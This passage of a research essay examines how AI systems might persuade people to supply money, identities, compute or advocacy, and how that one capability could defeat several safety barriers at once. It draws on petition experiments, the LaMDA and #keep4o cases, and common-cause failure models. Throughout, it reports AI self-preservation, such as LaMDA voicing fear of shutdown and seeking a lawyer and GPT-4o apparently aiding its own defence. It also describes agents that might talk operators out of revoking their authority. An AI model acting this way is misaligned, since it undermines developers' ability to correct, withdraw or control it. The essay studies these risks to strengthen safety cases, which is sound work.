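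Some requesters wanted more than labour. In May, 48.5% of the listings required action in the physical world, 30.9% asked for proof that identified the worker, and 24.4% required the worker to use or verify an account elsewhere. In February, eight listings asked workers to open accounts for somebody else, and one of these attracted 87 applications. Four more sought people to stand in for someone else professionally, including one at $60 an hour. Human criminals may have written these listings, but an agent with a modest budget could make similar offers. A claim that an agent lacks an identity or a body therefore partly depends on it also lacking money.

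Persuasion matters less here than in the donation experiments, because the worker gets something in return. It can still lower the price or make an odd task sound harmless. Mehta and Deshkumar note that workers see only the task's description, not its purpose, which removes one of the checks in the table, the helper's suspicion.

### Identity checks as a barrier

Hackenburg and colleagues found in experiments that AI was more persuasive than expert humans, but they caution that this skill does not give a system unlimited reach. Many of the places where it could talk to people require it to log in or prove who it is, and the researchers expect such controls to tighten as AI becomes more powerful.

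The objection is a serious one. Identity checks did not stop the North Korean schemes, but they forced the workers to find accomplices, and the accomplices went to prison. The checks also make large operations harder to hide, because each stolen identity belongs to someone who may notice, and the police can question each helper. These risks would add up for a system that needed thousands of verified accounts.

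Identity checks are less useful when the system needs only one account, because they usually confirm that a real person exists but not who will do the work. Even when a check works as designed, a willing helper can pass it and then let the system use the account. Whether the system can get an identity then depends on whether it can get a helper, which is the premise missing from the four-claim example.

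Many systems can also talk to people without first passing a check. An assistant already talks with its users, and an agent inside a company already exchanges messages with the engineers who can widen its permissions. Hackenburg and colleagues tested conversations between strangers and note that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective. An agent that has worked well with a team for months might therefore be more persuasive than their results suggest, although nobody in those studies had such a relationship with an AI system.

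Requiring systems to identify themselves as AI may not help much either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. That research was about persuasive messages, not requests for passwords, and an employee might be more careful about giving out a password than about changing an opinion.

Some proposals would adapt identity checks to agents. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends "Know Your Agent" checks, which would record who operates an agent, which person or company stands behind it, how much it may spend and how someone can revoke its authority. *SoK* describes a similar arrangement in which whoever deploys an agent passes the identity check and ties their legal identity to the agent.

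Such rules would make someone answerable for what an agent does and give many agents a recognised way to open accounts and make payments. A developer could then no longer argue that an agent is harmless because it has no identity. The safety case would have to rely on the spending limit and on someone revoking the agent's authority in time. A persuasive agent might ask for a higher limit or talk its operator out of revoking that authority.

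A false or borrowed identity helps an agent less when the reviewer examines the request itself. The maintainer in AISI's incident did not need to know that the friendly accounts were fake, because the proposed code was malicious whoever had sent it. A laboratory supplier can refuse to sell a dangerous sequence to anyone without a specific permit, and a company can require a second engineer to read every change to its permissions. Reviewers can still make mistakes, and an agent can try to persuade two people instead of one.

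## Persuading people to speak and act on an AI system's behalf

People can also support an AI system by arguing for it, signing petitions or pressing its developer to change a decision. A $10,000 gift helps one system, but advocacy can change the rules that inability claims depend on. If a campaign gets a cloud provider to drop its identity check, every system without an identity can rent compute more easily.

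In the four-claim example, all four claims stayed true while the system started with a helper and eventually obtained compute. Advocacy can make one of them false. If advocates persuade the provider to drop its identity check, the system no longer needs an identity to get compute, and an evaluator who recomputes the reachable set from the old claims will get the wrong answer.

Developers rely on many rules of this kind. A claim about amateurs may depend on the company selling its strongest model only to vetted customers. OpenAI's plan to deal with manipulation mainly after release depends on the company continuing to monitor closely. Developers also expect to be able to withdraw a model if they find that a claim about it was wrong. Users, employees and politicians can press the people who make these decisions to decide differently. A developer can't revoke the support of people outside the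 company the way it can revoke a password that an employee gave away.

### The petition experiments

The best evidence that AI can get people to act for a cause comes from *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, and collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. Each experiment used eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear war, child poverty and the treatment of mother pigs. Six petitions appeared in both experiments.

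The researchers assigned each participant a petition at random. About a fifth of the participants then chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic such as recycling. The rest talked to a system instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average. To count as having signed, a participant had to open a separate website, enter a name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition, and click a button.

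| Outcome | Effect in the first experiment | Effect in the second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Giving part of a bonus to the organisation | +8 pence | Not measured |
| Clicking a screen up to 100 times to raise money for it | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |
| Directing charity money to it instead of an alternative | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |

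At these rates, an AI system would need about eight conversations to get each extra signature in the first experiment and about five in the second. The models, instructions and some of the petitions changed between the experiments, so the increase doesn't show that newer models are better at getting people to sign.

The effects on giving were small. Participants could donate from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4, and even those with £2 or £4 gave only 12 pence more after talking to the persuasive AI. Each click raised three pence, so the extra clicks raised about seven pence per person. That result was no longer statistically significant without the child poverty petition.

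In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies. Some models appealed to emotion, while others helped the participant plan when and how to sign, or asked for a series of growing commitments. All eight strategies raised signatures, by between 16.2 and 23.7 percentage points. The most effective one let the model combine the other seven freely. A model trained to avoid emotional appeals would therefore still have other methods that work about as well. The researchers suggest that the main obstacle may be getting people to talk to the AI at all.

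### Changing minds and getting people to act

The researchers also measured how much each conversation changed people's support for the petition, to test whether the conditions that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. Across the first experiment's 15 conditions, which combined five models with three types of conversation, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Across the second experiment's eight strategies, it was 0.18. Neither correlation was statistically distinguishable from zero.

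These correlations compare conditions, not individuals, so they don't show that people sign petitions regardless of what they believe. They are also too imprecise to rule out a fairly strong relationship. By the usual formula, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.55 in the first experiment, and between about −0.6 and 0.8 in the second.

Other results from the experiments are stronger evidence of a gap between attitudes and behaviour. In the second experiment, every strategy raised signatures by at least 16 points, including some that produced no statistically significant change in attitudes. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst of the eight ways to get them to sign. In both experiments, conditions in which people reported learning more also changed attitudes more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85) but did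 not produce more signatures (−0.15 and −0.16).

The conversations changed attitudes mostly among participants who had not already supported the petition, but increased signing mostly among those who had. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether this was because supporters' attitudes had no room to rise, and found that it was not. Someone who already wants to end child poverty may still need a reason to sign the petition.

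A test of attitude change therefore cannot by itself support a claim that a system is unable to mobilise people. A model using one of the weaker strategies could fail an attitude test and still produce about one extra signature for every six conversations.

Much of the earlier evidence measures whether people agree, not whether they act. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measured agreement with political statements and found that a conversation with AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message. Conversation may not have the same advantage when the aim is to get people to act. Google DeepMind's tests do measure behaviour, but its manipulation threshold also requires a change in beliefs. Read literally, the threshold would exclude a model that only mobilised people who already agreed with it.

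Signing a petition involves little effort or risk, so the experiments are weak evidence of whether somebody would risk a job or break a rule. The researchers paid people to take part, as in the donation study, and the petitions came from established organisations such as Save the Children. None of the petitions were for the benefit of an AI system, and people might be warier of a system that asked for help for itself. Evidence about that has to come from real cases.

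### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot he was working on, was a person. That March, Lemoine and a collaborator held nine conversations with it and edited them into a single interview for their colleagues, *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022).

LaMDA's answers include appeals for support. It said it had a deep fear of being turned off and wanted everyone to understand that it was a person. The collaborator compared it to Johnny 5, a film robot that struggles to convince people it is sentient but finds some friends who believe it. LaMDA replied that it needed more friends like Johnny 5's and asked whether they could find someone.

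But the two engineers had invited these answers. Near the start, Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if this was true. Later he told it that the purpose of the conversation was to convince more engineers. A chatbot that tends to go along with its user could have given the same answers without any aim of its own, so the transcript is weak evidence that LaMDA was seeking support.

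Lemoine said that LaMDA asked him to find it a lawyer, as Lodewick (2022) reports in *Google’s suspended AI engineer corrects the record*. By his account, he invited a lawyer to his house, and LaMDA talked to the lawyer and chose to retain him. Lemoine also spoke to a member of the House Judiciary Committee about Google's treatment of the system, according to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*.

*The Curious Case of LaMDA, the AI that Claimed to Be Sentient* (Story, 2022) reports that, according to Lemoine, LaMDA wanted Google to treat it as an employee and researchers to ask for its consent before experimenting on it, among other things. Requiring consent would have changed a rule that inability claims depend on, because a system that could refuse a test could keep its developer from learning that a claim was false.

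Google did not agree to either demand. It put Lemoine on leave in June and fired him in July for violating its employment and data security policies. LaMDA had gained publicity, but it no longer had its advocate inside the company. Google called Lemoine's claims "wholly unfounded" (CNN, 2022), and outside experts also rejected them (Kahn, 2022, *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*). Lemoine said the lawyer backed off after major firms threatened him.

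The case shows that an AI system far less capable than current ones can win a committed advocate, even one who risks his job. It doesn't show how often this happens, because nobody counted the employees who talked to LaMDA and did nothing. Google also risked little by refusing, since LaMDA had no paying customers who might leave.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI's GPT-4o had many such customers. OpenAI released the model in May 2024, and it was the default in ChatGPT for 451 days. By the summer of 2025, the company knew the model had problems. In April, it had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. Willison quotes a later statement in which OpenAI admitted that the model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. OpenAI published that statement only days before August 7, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It presented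 the change as an upgrade, not as a response to those problems.

Users objected at once, many under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, often as a friend or companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, but some of the protest took place outside the hashtag. One complaint on Reddit received 10,000 upvotes, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

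Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake, Futurism reported. The campaign therefore kept a model with known weaknesses in use for another six months. Persuasion that fades within months, as it did in the experiments with professional canvassers, can still change a decision that takes only days.

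Some evidence suggests that GPT-4o contributed to its own defence. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" described receiving many private messages asking for the model's return, and wrote that many were "clearly written by 4o" (post reproduced in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). But roon was presumably judging by the style, and people who used GPT-4o for their other writing may have asked it to draft their complaints.

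In the essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez looked through hundreds of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and described AI "personas" that got users to post manifestos, set up websites and campaign for AI rights on their behalf. Most of the cases began with GPT-4o. Lopez suspected that GPT-4o's return was not just luck and warned that future models would know the tactic works. Because Lopez went looking for such accounts, they can't show how common the behaviour is. Lopez also conceded that users often wanted to bring out these personas. A commenter replied that users who believed they were helping a sentient being in trouble might be acting from misguided altruism.

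None of this establishes that GPT-4o's replies included requests to campaign for its return, and such requests may not have been necessary. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the flattery in the April update to too much weight on short-term feedback, such as users' thumbs-up ratings. Training a model on people's approval favours whatever makes them like it, and people who like a model may defend it without being asked. A test for attempts to recruit supporters would miss this effect.

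### What the campaign could and could not change

The campaign was soon about safeguards as well as access. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. The petition *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model* objected to this but drew only 513 signatures.

For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts by 6,270 authors from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 57,419 posts with enough text to classify, about 20% asked OpenAI to restore or keep access, and 10% asked it to stop or reverse interventions in the model's behaviour, including switching and safety mechanisms. These shares are approximate because Wu used GPT-4o mini to classify the posts and has not finished checking its reliability.

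OpenAI said in its retirement announcement (OpenAI, 2026) that user feedback had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It also promised to reduce unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses". Users' complaints can therefore affect how later models behave, although reducing unnecessary refusals doesn't necessarily make a model less safe.

The campaign failed to save GPT-4o a second time. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13. By then only 0.1% of users chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated could mean about 100,000 people. Wu found that posting under the hashtag peaked around the retirement. Business customers kept some access until April 3.

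The number of posts therefore doesn't explain why the first campaign succeeded and the second failed. In August, OpenAI removed the model without warning while many paying customers still relied on it. In February, OpenAI gave two weeks' notice, most users had already stopped using the model, and newer models designed to be warmer were available. Users' dependence seems to have given the first campaign much of its power, which suggests that a developer will find a model hardest to withdraw when it is most popular.

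A developer would have stronger reasons to stick to its decision to withdraw a model if the model could help someone build a weapon, and a government might insist on the withdrawal. The GPT-4o case is not evidence that users could overturn such a decision. But the danger may be uncertain at first, while the loss to users is immediate, and a six-month delay in withdrawing the model could matter a great deal.

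### When the advocates may be right

Some advocacy deserves to succeed. People who had built their work around GPT-4o had good reason to want notice before losing it. The #keep4o community reported that 79% of the users in its research who relied on the model for accessibility found it harder or impossible to use because of the switching. The campaign gathered this figure itself, so it may not represent disabled users in general, but a safeguard can harm the people it is supposed to protect. Lopez, who was alarmed by much of what the personas did, considered campaigning for AI rights legitimate and mostly honest. If an AI system had interests that mattered morally, somebody would need to speak for them.

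If advocates persuade a developer to loosen its monitoring, any inability claim that assumed the stricter monitoring loses its support, even if the advocates are right. Whether they are right does matter for how the developer should respond to advocacy, because trying to silence users would also suppress complaints that could improve the system. A developer can instead record which rules each claim assumes and reassess the claim before changing those rules. For example, when OpenAI restored GPT-4o, any claim that assumed the model was out of use needed reassessing.

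## How shared dependence on persuasion changes the probability of harm

People sometimes give AI systems money, access and support. How much this should raise a developer's estimate of the risk of serious harm depends on what the estimate already assumes. The estimate may leave out persuasion, or it may count persuasion separately at each step even though one persuasive system could affect every step at once.

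### An estimate that assumes no extra resources

Suppose a developer tests a system that has no money or servers of its own. The developer puts the probability that it will cause serious harm in the coming year at 0.001. With extra resources, the probability would be 0.1, and there is a 0.05 probability that the system will persuade somebody to supply them.

The figure of 0.001 is a conditional probability, because it applies only if the system gets no extra resources. For the overall probability, the developer has to weight each case by how likely it is:

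0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00095 + 0.005 = 0.00595

This is about six times the original figure. About 84% of the risk comes from the 5% of cases in which persuasion succeeds, so more tests of the system without resources would examine only the remaining 16%. Even a 1% chance of successful persuasion would double the original figure.

The calculation is correct only if 0.1 is the probability of harm given that persuasion has worked. A tester who gives the system the resources may underestimate this probability, because a system that can obtain them through persuasion may also be more capable in other ways. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, expect AI capabilities to be highly correlated across the steps of a risk scenario. For example, a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection.

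The 0.05 also has to cover every attempt the system makes during the year. If each request independently had a one in a thousand chance of success, about 50 requests would be enough to reach 5%. Real attempts are not independent, because a system can learn from refusals. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) gives the example of phishing attackers who use 100 failures to design their next attempt. An analyst who treats every attempt as equally likely to succeed will underestimate the chance that one eventually does.

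### Three barriers that must all fail

Suppose a system can cause harm only if three employees all fail to stop it: an engineer who approves access, an accountant who approves payments, and a security analyst who reviews alerts. Each has a 0.05 probability of failing during the year, whether through carelessness or persuasion. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.05³ = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000.

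Independence means the engineer's failure gives us no reason to expect the accountant to fail too. That is hard to believe if the same system is trying to persuade both.

Suppose the system has a 0.02 probability of being strongly persuasive, and a strongly persuasive system defeats each barrier with probability 0.8. Strong persuasion is then a common cause, meaning a single event or ability that makes several safety barriers fail together. To isolate the effect of dependence, we keep each barrier's overall probability of failure at 0.05. Strong persuasion accounts for 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 of this. The other 0.034 comes from the 98% of cases without strong persuasion, so each barrier fails in those cases with probability 0.034 / 0.98, or about 0.0347.

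If the three failures are independent once we know whether the system is strongly persuasive, the probability that all three happen is:

0.02 × 0.8³ + 0.98 × 0.0347³ ≈ 0.01024 + 0.00004 ≈ 0.0103

That is about 1 in 97, roughly 82 times the probability if the barriers failed independently. Each barrier still fails 5% of the time, so an auditor who checked them one at a time would find no change.

Multiplying the probabilities still works if each one is conditional on the earlier failures. Touzet and colleagues report a formula of this kind, which multiplies the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that the misuse causes harm. In the example, the engineer fails with probability 0.05. If the engineer has failed, the accountant fails with probability 0.28, and if both have failed, the analyst fails with probability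 0.74. The probabilities rise because each failure is evidence that the system is strongly persuasive.

The correlation between any two of the failures is only about 0.24. In *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) call it a common myth of risk assessment that analysts can safely ignore small correlations. They point out that dependence matters most for extreme outcomes, and the failure of every barrier at once is one.

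The error from assuming that barriers fail independently grows with the number of barriers. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the probability is 0.1, so nine of the ten add no protection.

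A developer who assumes independence can therefore meet almost any safety target on paper by adding barriers. Six independent barriers, each with a 5% failure rate, would be enough to meet Buhl and colleagues' limit of one in ten million per year. If strong persuasion were a common cause of failure, six barriers would leave a probability of harm of about 0.005, and the developer would need 55 barriers to meet the limit.

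Adding or substituting a barrier that persuasion can't defeat helps much more. Suppose the developer replaced the security analyst with a hardware limit that also failed 5% of the time, but for unrelated reasons. The probability that every barrier fails would drop from 0.0103 to 0.0007. Keeping the analyst and adding a fourth employee, as easy to persuade as the others, would reduce it only to 0.0082.

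Dung and Mai draw a similar conclusion for research. They would often favour a technique that fails under different conditions from the others over one that fails less often but under the same conditions. They compared seven ways of training or designing AI systems to behave safely, and judged that the three cheapest shared almost all of the seven weaknesses they considered. Their analysis is exploratory, and persuasion of people is not one of those weaknesses. But they mention that a superintelligent chatbot with no goals of its own might still manipulate people into giving it more tools.

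### Bounds that need no assumption about dependence

A developer who doesn't know how the failures are related can still put limits on the answer. The Fréchet bounds give the lowest and highest probability that several events all happen, using only the probability of each one. For n events with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the probability that all of them happen is:

- at least p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1), or 0 if that is negative
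- at most the smallest of the individual probabilities

According to Ferson and colleagues, George Boole had published bounds of this type by 1854, and Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that nobody can improve on them without information about dependence.

The probability that all three barriers fail is between 0 and 0.05. It can't exceed 0.05 because all three can't fail together more often than the engineer fails. It would be 0 if all three never failed together, for instance because a tricked engineer always warned the other two in time.

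If a probability of 0.05 would be acceptable, the developer doesn't need to study dependence. Otherwise, the safety case needs evidence about how the failures are related, because the true probability could be up to 400 times the figure calculated by assuming the failures are independent.

Knowing only whether the dependence is positive or negative narrows the range of possible probabilities. Ferson and colleagues give bounds for positively dependent events, meaning that one makes the other more likely, or at least no less likely. Extended to three barriers, the bounds are 0.000125 and 0.05, so the figure for independent barriers becomes the best case. Positive dependence is plausible when one system is persuading everybody, but a developer should not assume it, because a tricked employee may warn the others.

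### Three routes to the same harm

Dependence can also lower the estimated probability of harm. Suppose any one of the three employees could give the system everything it needs. Each still fails with probability 0.05, but harm now requires only one failure.

If three employees each have a 0.05 probability of failing and their failures are independent, the probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95³, or about 0.143. If the failures are completely dependent, either all three employees fail or none does, so the probability is 0.05. For any dependence between the failures, the Fréchet bounds run from the largest individual probability to the sum of the probabilities, capped at 1, which gives 0.05 to 0.15 here.

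| How the failures are related | All three must fail | Any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| No two ever coincide | 0 | 0.15 |
| Independent | 0.000125 | 0.143 |
| Strong persuasion is a common cause | 0.0103 | 0.118 |
| Completely dependent | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The same common cause makes harm 82 times more likely when all three barriers must fail, but about 17% less likely when any one of three routes is enough. The average number of failures per year is 0.15 in every row. Dependence concentrates those failures in fewer years, so years with at least one failure become rarer and years with all three become more common.

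Inability claims about separate dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, are more like routes to harm than barriers, because a developer needs all of them to be true. Shared dependence on persuasion may make it less likely that any claim fails, but more likely that several fail together. Within each danger, the system usually has to get past several barriers. A full estimate will therefore include both routes and barriers, and nobody can tell in advance whether correcting for dependence will raise or lower it.

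All of this assumes that the 0.05 already includes persuasion. If the developer left persuasion out of that estimate, each employee's true probability of failure is 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.065. The probability that at least one fails is then about 0.160, which is higher than the independent figure of 0.143. A developer therefore can't use dependence to justify a lower estimate unless every probability in it already includes persuasion.

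### Confidence in a whole safety case

A safety case also combines many uncertain parts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), which is separate from the review of DeepMind's case, examines a small part of the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues. The claim there is that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline. Three narrower claims support it: monitoring detects such attacks within one day, staff revise the safety case within five days, and they take the model offline within one more.

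Each of the three claims rests on some evidence and on an assumption that the evidence is relevant. A further assumption connects the claims to the conclusion, so the argument has seven components and needs all of them.

Barrett and colleagues combined the components in two ways. The product method multiplies the confidence in each. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts (1 minus each confidence) and subtracts the total from 1. With illustrative confidences of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 in the evidence, and some doubt about the assumptions, the product method gave an overall confidence of 0.2. The sum-of-doubts method gave a negative number, which they rounded up to 0.

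They then worked out how much confidence each component would need for an overall confidence of 95%:

- Product method: p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9927
- Sum-of-doubts method: 1 − 7(1 − p) = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9929

Both methods require about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers could achieve this for claims about future events, and a complete safety case has many more than seven components.

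They also write that both methods assume independence, but only the product method does. The sum of the probabilities that each component is false is an upper bound (the Fréchet bound) on the probability that at least one is false, however the components are related. The two are equal only if no two components can be false together. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which describes the framework they used, calls the sum-of-doubts method sound, though often highly conservative. If the seven components were independent, 99.29% confidence in each would give slightly more than 95% overall.

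The difference matters because Barrett and colleagues give good reasons to doubt independence in this example. The same budget and people may support monitoring, revision and shutdown, and the decision to take the model offline depends on what the monitoring finds. The product method is unjustified in such a case, but the sum-of-doubts method remains valid.

Persuasion could make several components false at once, for instance if an AI agent convinced the team that an alert was harmless and that a shutdown could wait. Adding this possibility to the doubt about every component would count it repeatedly. Suppose that all other doubts add up to 0.05, that strong persuasion has a probability of 0.02, and that it would defeat each of the seven components with probability 0.8. Counting persuasion seven times adds 0.112 to the total doubt and leaves a guaranteed confidence of about 84%. Listing it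 once, as an eighth doubt of 0.02, leaves 93%. Both are valid lower bounds, but the second is closer to the truth and shows reviewers the shared weakness.

### Common-cause failure in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem for decades, because reactors depend on backup equipment that one event can disable. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant from the electricity grid. The emergency diesel generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site and disabled all but one of them, and three reactors melted down. The generator that kept running was cooled by air instead of seawater and stood in a separate building.

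Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Multiplying the generators' individual failure rates would have made the loss of nearly all of them look almost impossible. Ferson and colleagues note that common causes often contribute more to engineering risk than random equipment faults do. Their examples include fire, flooding, and a shared history of manufacture or use.

The simplest way to include common causes is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β (beta) of each component's probability of failure, Q, comes from causes that disable every component in the group, and that the rest comes from causes that affect one component alone. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a software company's manual, explains that the model ignores the chance that several components will fail independently at the same time. The probability that all the components fail is then β × Q.

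If Q is 0.05 and β is 0.1, all three barriers in the earlier example fail together with probability 0.005. That is 40 times the probability if they failed independently, even though the common cause accounts for only one in ten failures. A β of about 0.2 gives roughly the same result as the persuasion example.

The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that the common cause always disables the whole group. In the persuasion example, a strongly persuasive system persuades all three employees only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.512). *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts of American nuclear plants now mostly use the more detailed alpha-factor and multiple Greek letter models, which allow a common cause to disable some components but not others. The beta factor is still used elsewhere, and the textbook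 *Risk Assessment* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems, suggests it.

Nuclear analysts can also estimate these shares from experience. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory search power plant reports for equipment failures with a common cause and enter them in a database for the NRC, the American nuclear regulator. AI developers have no comparable record of how often one system has persuaded several people in the same organisation. Unlike a flood, an AI system can also pick its targets and change its approach after a refusal, so a rate based on past cases could soon be out of date.

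### Whether anyone can estimate the inputs

A sceptic may object that nobody knows whether the chance of strong persuasion is 0.02, 0.2 or 0.0002, and that a figure like 0.0103 only makes a guess look scientific. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, take this problem seriously. An insurer can check a flood model against actual floods, but the AI catastrophes that risk models describe have not happened. Dependence makes the problem worse because the number of pairs of inputs that might be correlated grows quickly, from ten in a model with five inputs to 45 in a model with ten. Jackson and colleagues warn that the extra inputs needed to describe these correlations may be so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of adding them. Touzet and colleagues favour putting numbers on AI risk but also warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise.

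Asking experts helps only to a degree. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a structured procedure in which experts give a best guess and a range for each input, and experienced forecasters question their reasoning. The nuclear industry also relies on expert judgement. But Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to make informed estimates without any data to start from. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues provide data on small donations and petition signatures, which are a weak basis for estimating how often an engineer would widen an agent's permissions.

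More advanced mathematics doesn't remove the difficulty either. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) uses a copula, a function that joins separate probability distributions into one, and describes the dependence with a table of correlations. In the three-barrier example, every pair of failures has a correlation of about 0.24. Those correlations alone are compatible with any joint probability from 0 to 0.014. The copula fixes one value in that range, and an analyst may not notice.

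Describing the cause itself is more transparent. Touzet and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, diagrams that show which events influence which others and how strongly. The three-barrier example is a small Bayesian network with one cause and three effects, and a reviewer can dispute the 0.02 or the 0.8 directly.

The sceptic's objection also applies to the figure that assumes independence. A developer who multiplies 0.05 by itself three times has also estimated the dependence, as exactly zero. Jackson and colleagues say that most current AI risk models make this assumption and that it is rarely justified. The table shows how the result changes across a range of dependence values, with each barrier's overall probability of failure held at 0.05.

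| Probability of strong persuasion | It defeats each barrier with probability 0.3 | With probability 0.5 | With probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.00018 (1.4 times the independent figure) | 0.00037 (2.9 times) | 0.0011 (9 times) |
| 0.01 | 0.00038 (3 times) | 0.0013 (11 times) | 0.0052 (42 times) |
| 0.02 | 0.00063 (5 times) | 0.0026 (21 times) | 0.0103 (82 times) |

The nine results differ by a factor of almost 60, so none is a reliable estimate of the risk. But all nine are higher than the independent figure, and in eight, strong persuasion accounts for more than two-thirds of the total.

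Relying on the independent figure would require evidence that rules out even a small chance of strong persuasion. If strong persuasion defeats each barrier with probability 0.8, a 1 in 4,000 chance of strong persuasion is enough to double the estimate. By a common rule of thumb, a tester would need about 12,000 independent trials with no successes to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. Researchers have run that many persuasive conversations about policies and donations, but running as many realistic attempts to persuade a company's engineers would be much harder.

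Jackson and colleagues point out that some decisions need less precision than others. A regulator enforcing a limit on risk may need a cautious upper bound, whereas a developer choosing between two safeguards only needs to know which is better. Suppose the developer is choosing between two candidates for a fourth barrier, each with a 5% failure rate, and persuasion can defeat only one of them. The other gives the lower risk for every combination in the table.

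The value of 0.02 may also express the developer's uncertainty about whether the system has a strong persuasive ability, one that would probably change little from week to week. In that case, 0.0103 is an average of two risks. If the system is strongly persuasive, the probability that all three barriers fail is about 0.51. If it is not, the probability is about 0.00004, or 1 in 24,000. A good test of the system's persuasive ability could show the developer which figure is closer to the truth, but testing the engineer, the accountant and the analyst for ordinary mistakes could not.

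## Ways to assess the claims together

A developer who suspects that persuasion could undermine several claims at once needs a joint assessment of them, including how the failure of one would affect the others. The five available approaches differ most in how they treat the premise that the system will not get a trusted helper, which is missing from the four-claim example.

| Approach | Treatment of the missing premise | Main cost |
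|---|---|---|
| Granting the resources | Assume it is false and see what the system can do | A test with realistic resources but no real harm |
| Claiming that persuasion will fail | Add it to the safety case and test it | Thousands of paid participants |
| Keeping a register of assumptions | Discover that nothing supports it | Staff time |
| Running whole scenarios | Let the system look for a helper among volunteers | Weeks of work for each run |
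| Monitoring after release | Watch for signs that it has become false | Continual checks on users' conversations |

### Granting the resources

Evaluators can first give the system what it might otherwise persuade people to provide: a budget, working accounts, servers, and staff who carry out any safe instruction without asking why. The evaluators then set the usual proxy tasks.

In the four-claim example, evaluators could give the system plenty of compute and test whether it can do serious harm. If it can't, the developer no longer has to rely on the claims about identities, money and compute. If it can, safety depends on keeping compute away from it. The evaluators could also give the system only a willing helper and watch how far it gets, which would test something the reachable set leaves out, such as whether a bank would accept the helper's application.

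*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports a test in which researchers supplied the compute because they treated acquiring resources and self-replicating as separate abilities. That is a sensible way to study replication, but a developer who uses such a result still has to assess whether the system could get the compute.

The evaluators must decide how much money to give the system. A system that fails with $1,000 might succeed with $100,000, so the result applies only to amounts up to the one tested. Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety for the difficulty of tasks, and evaluators could use one for money too. If the developer thinks the system could realistically raise $10,000, the evaluators might give it $100,000.

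Helpers also bring their own skills, so if a virologist follows the system's instructions and succeeds, it may be unclear how much the system contributed. For claims about misuse, evaluators can give a comparison group the same money and helpers but no AI system. This comparison is less useful when the system acts on its own, because the helpers might never have started the project without it.

Tests that use simulated resources can overstate or understate what an AI system can do. A mock bank that approves everybody makes the system look more capable than it is, while a mock helper with a fixed script makes it look less capable. Using real resources avoids this problem but can put outsiders at risk, such as the software maintainer in AISI's cybersecurity test.

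### Claiming that persuasion will fail

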